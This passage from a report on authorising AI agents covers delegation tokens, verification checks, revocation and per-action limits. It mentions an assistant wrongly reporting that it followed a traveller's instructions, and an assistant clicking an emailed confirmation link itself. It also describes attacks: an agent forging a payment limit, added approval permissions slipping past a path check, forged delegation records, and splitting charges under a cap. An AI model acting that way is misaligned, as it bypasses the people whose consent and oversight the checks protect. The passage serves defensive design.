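Details can also get lost when one agent passes a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains in which one agent summarises the user's task and gives the next agent only part of it, and that agent then acts with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The airline could then authenticate the request but not connect it to anything the traveller had agreed to.

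OAuth's existing method for exchanging tokens can list the agents that handled a request earlier, but that list is only a history, and the airline must not base its decision on it. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) says the list omits the limits that applied at each step. The server that issues the token writes the list without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the task.

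Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, proposes a chain of tokens in which each agent can pass on only as much authority as it received. Suppose the traveller's token allows one change for up to $150 until midnight, and the assistant gives the rebooking agent a token for the same change, limited to $120 and one hour. Under the draft, the airline would check that:

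1. an issuer it trusts signed the first token, and the signature on the second is valid too;
2. the second token contains a fingerprint of the first, so nobody can attach it to a more generous grant;
3. the second token allows no more than the first and expires no later;
4. the chain is no longer than the first token permits;
5. the sender of the request holds the key named in the second token;
6. nobody has revoked either token;
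7. the requested change is within the limits of the second token.

A missing limit counts as unlimited, so the rebooking agent's token would fail if it didn't include a maximum price. The airline can run all these checks itself, except that it must fetch a list of revoked tokens. If its copy is out of date, it may accept a token that the traveller has already cancelled.

The €9,000 claim shows why the first signature matters. In that experiment, the hospital's agent held the single secret key that protected the payment limit. A valid code proved only that somebody with the key had written the limit, not that the limit was unchanged. In Asor's design, the hospital's agent could sign its own token but couldn't forge the issuer's signature on the first token.

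Donno and colleagues also found that checking which agents took part can miss a change in their permissions. They took the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent and added permission to approve payments. The path check accepted the change because it confirmed only that the right agents appeared in the right order. Comparing the permissions at each step, as Asor proposes, would catch the addition.

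Someone who stole the rebooking agent's key might add a false record that the assistant had given that agent a task. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* compares several ways to record a chain of delegation and finds that the one that resists this forgery requires both sides to sign each handover, so the thief would also need the assistant operator's key.

Revocation also has to reach agents that are already working. If the traveller cancels the task, the assistant may stop while the rebooking agent carries on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls such agents "orphaned instances" and argues that a change of permission must interrupt work in progress. *AGENTCAP* (2026), another design for tokens that can only lose authority, checks every link afresh for revocation each time. That would stop the next request but would not undo an action the airline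 had already completed.

Computing time is unlikely to hold back such checks. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, the full set took a median of about 5 milliseconds on one computer, excluding network delays. The lack of a common format is a bigger obstacle. Asor has proposed one approach and Krishnan and Parecki another, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six variants, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. The IETF group's draft charter for Web Bot Auth excludes interfaces between agents. An airline that required a verifiable chain today would have to choose a format that few of the agents contacting it were likely to support.

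### Limits on the action itself

A service can reduce harm without knowing who sent a request. Loosemore recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation from the person, receipts, and a way to undo actions.

If the airline asked for confirmation only above $150, it would also have to add up the cost of changes made over a day, or an agent could make ten at $140 each without confirmation. An assistant with access to the traveller's email could click a confirmation link itself, so the fingerprint or face check on her phone would be safer.

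A receipt sent directly to her would show the new flight and the fee, even if the assistant wrongly reported that it had followed her instructions. She could then reverse the change if the airline had held her old seat for a few hours. Holding a seat on a full flight might lose the airline a sale, so it would probably offer reversals only for some fares or charge for them.

These safeguards could remove much of the need to refuse unsigned agents. The gift card shop in the earlier model, with agent business worth 100 and avoidable harm of 60, refused unsigned requests once operators signed 40% of that business. If caps, confirmations and reversals prevented two thirds of the harm, refusal would avoid only 20, so the shop would not refuse until operators signed 80%. The safeguards are good for the shop and its customers, but they weaken the pressure on operators to sign, unless the shop waives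 confirmations for signed requests with a suitable grant.

Limits on individual actions don't help much against large numbers of small ones. An attacker who controls a thousand customer accounts can take $100 from each without reaching a $150 cap. Legitimate requests can also overwhelm a service. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. These objections came from people using AI, not from agents acting on their own, and each may have been proper. Loosemore also doubts that methods that work for payments will work for benefits, health and housing.

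Some harm is irreversible. If a receipt arrives after the plane has left, the traveller still misses her meeting. Once an agent has sent her passport number to a stranger, nobody can take it back, so the airline still has to control which agents can read it.
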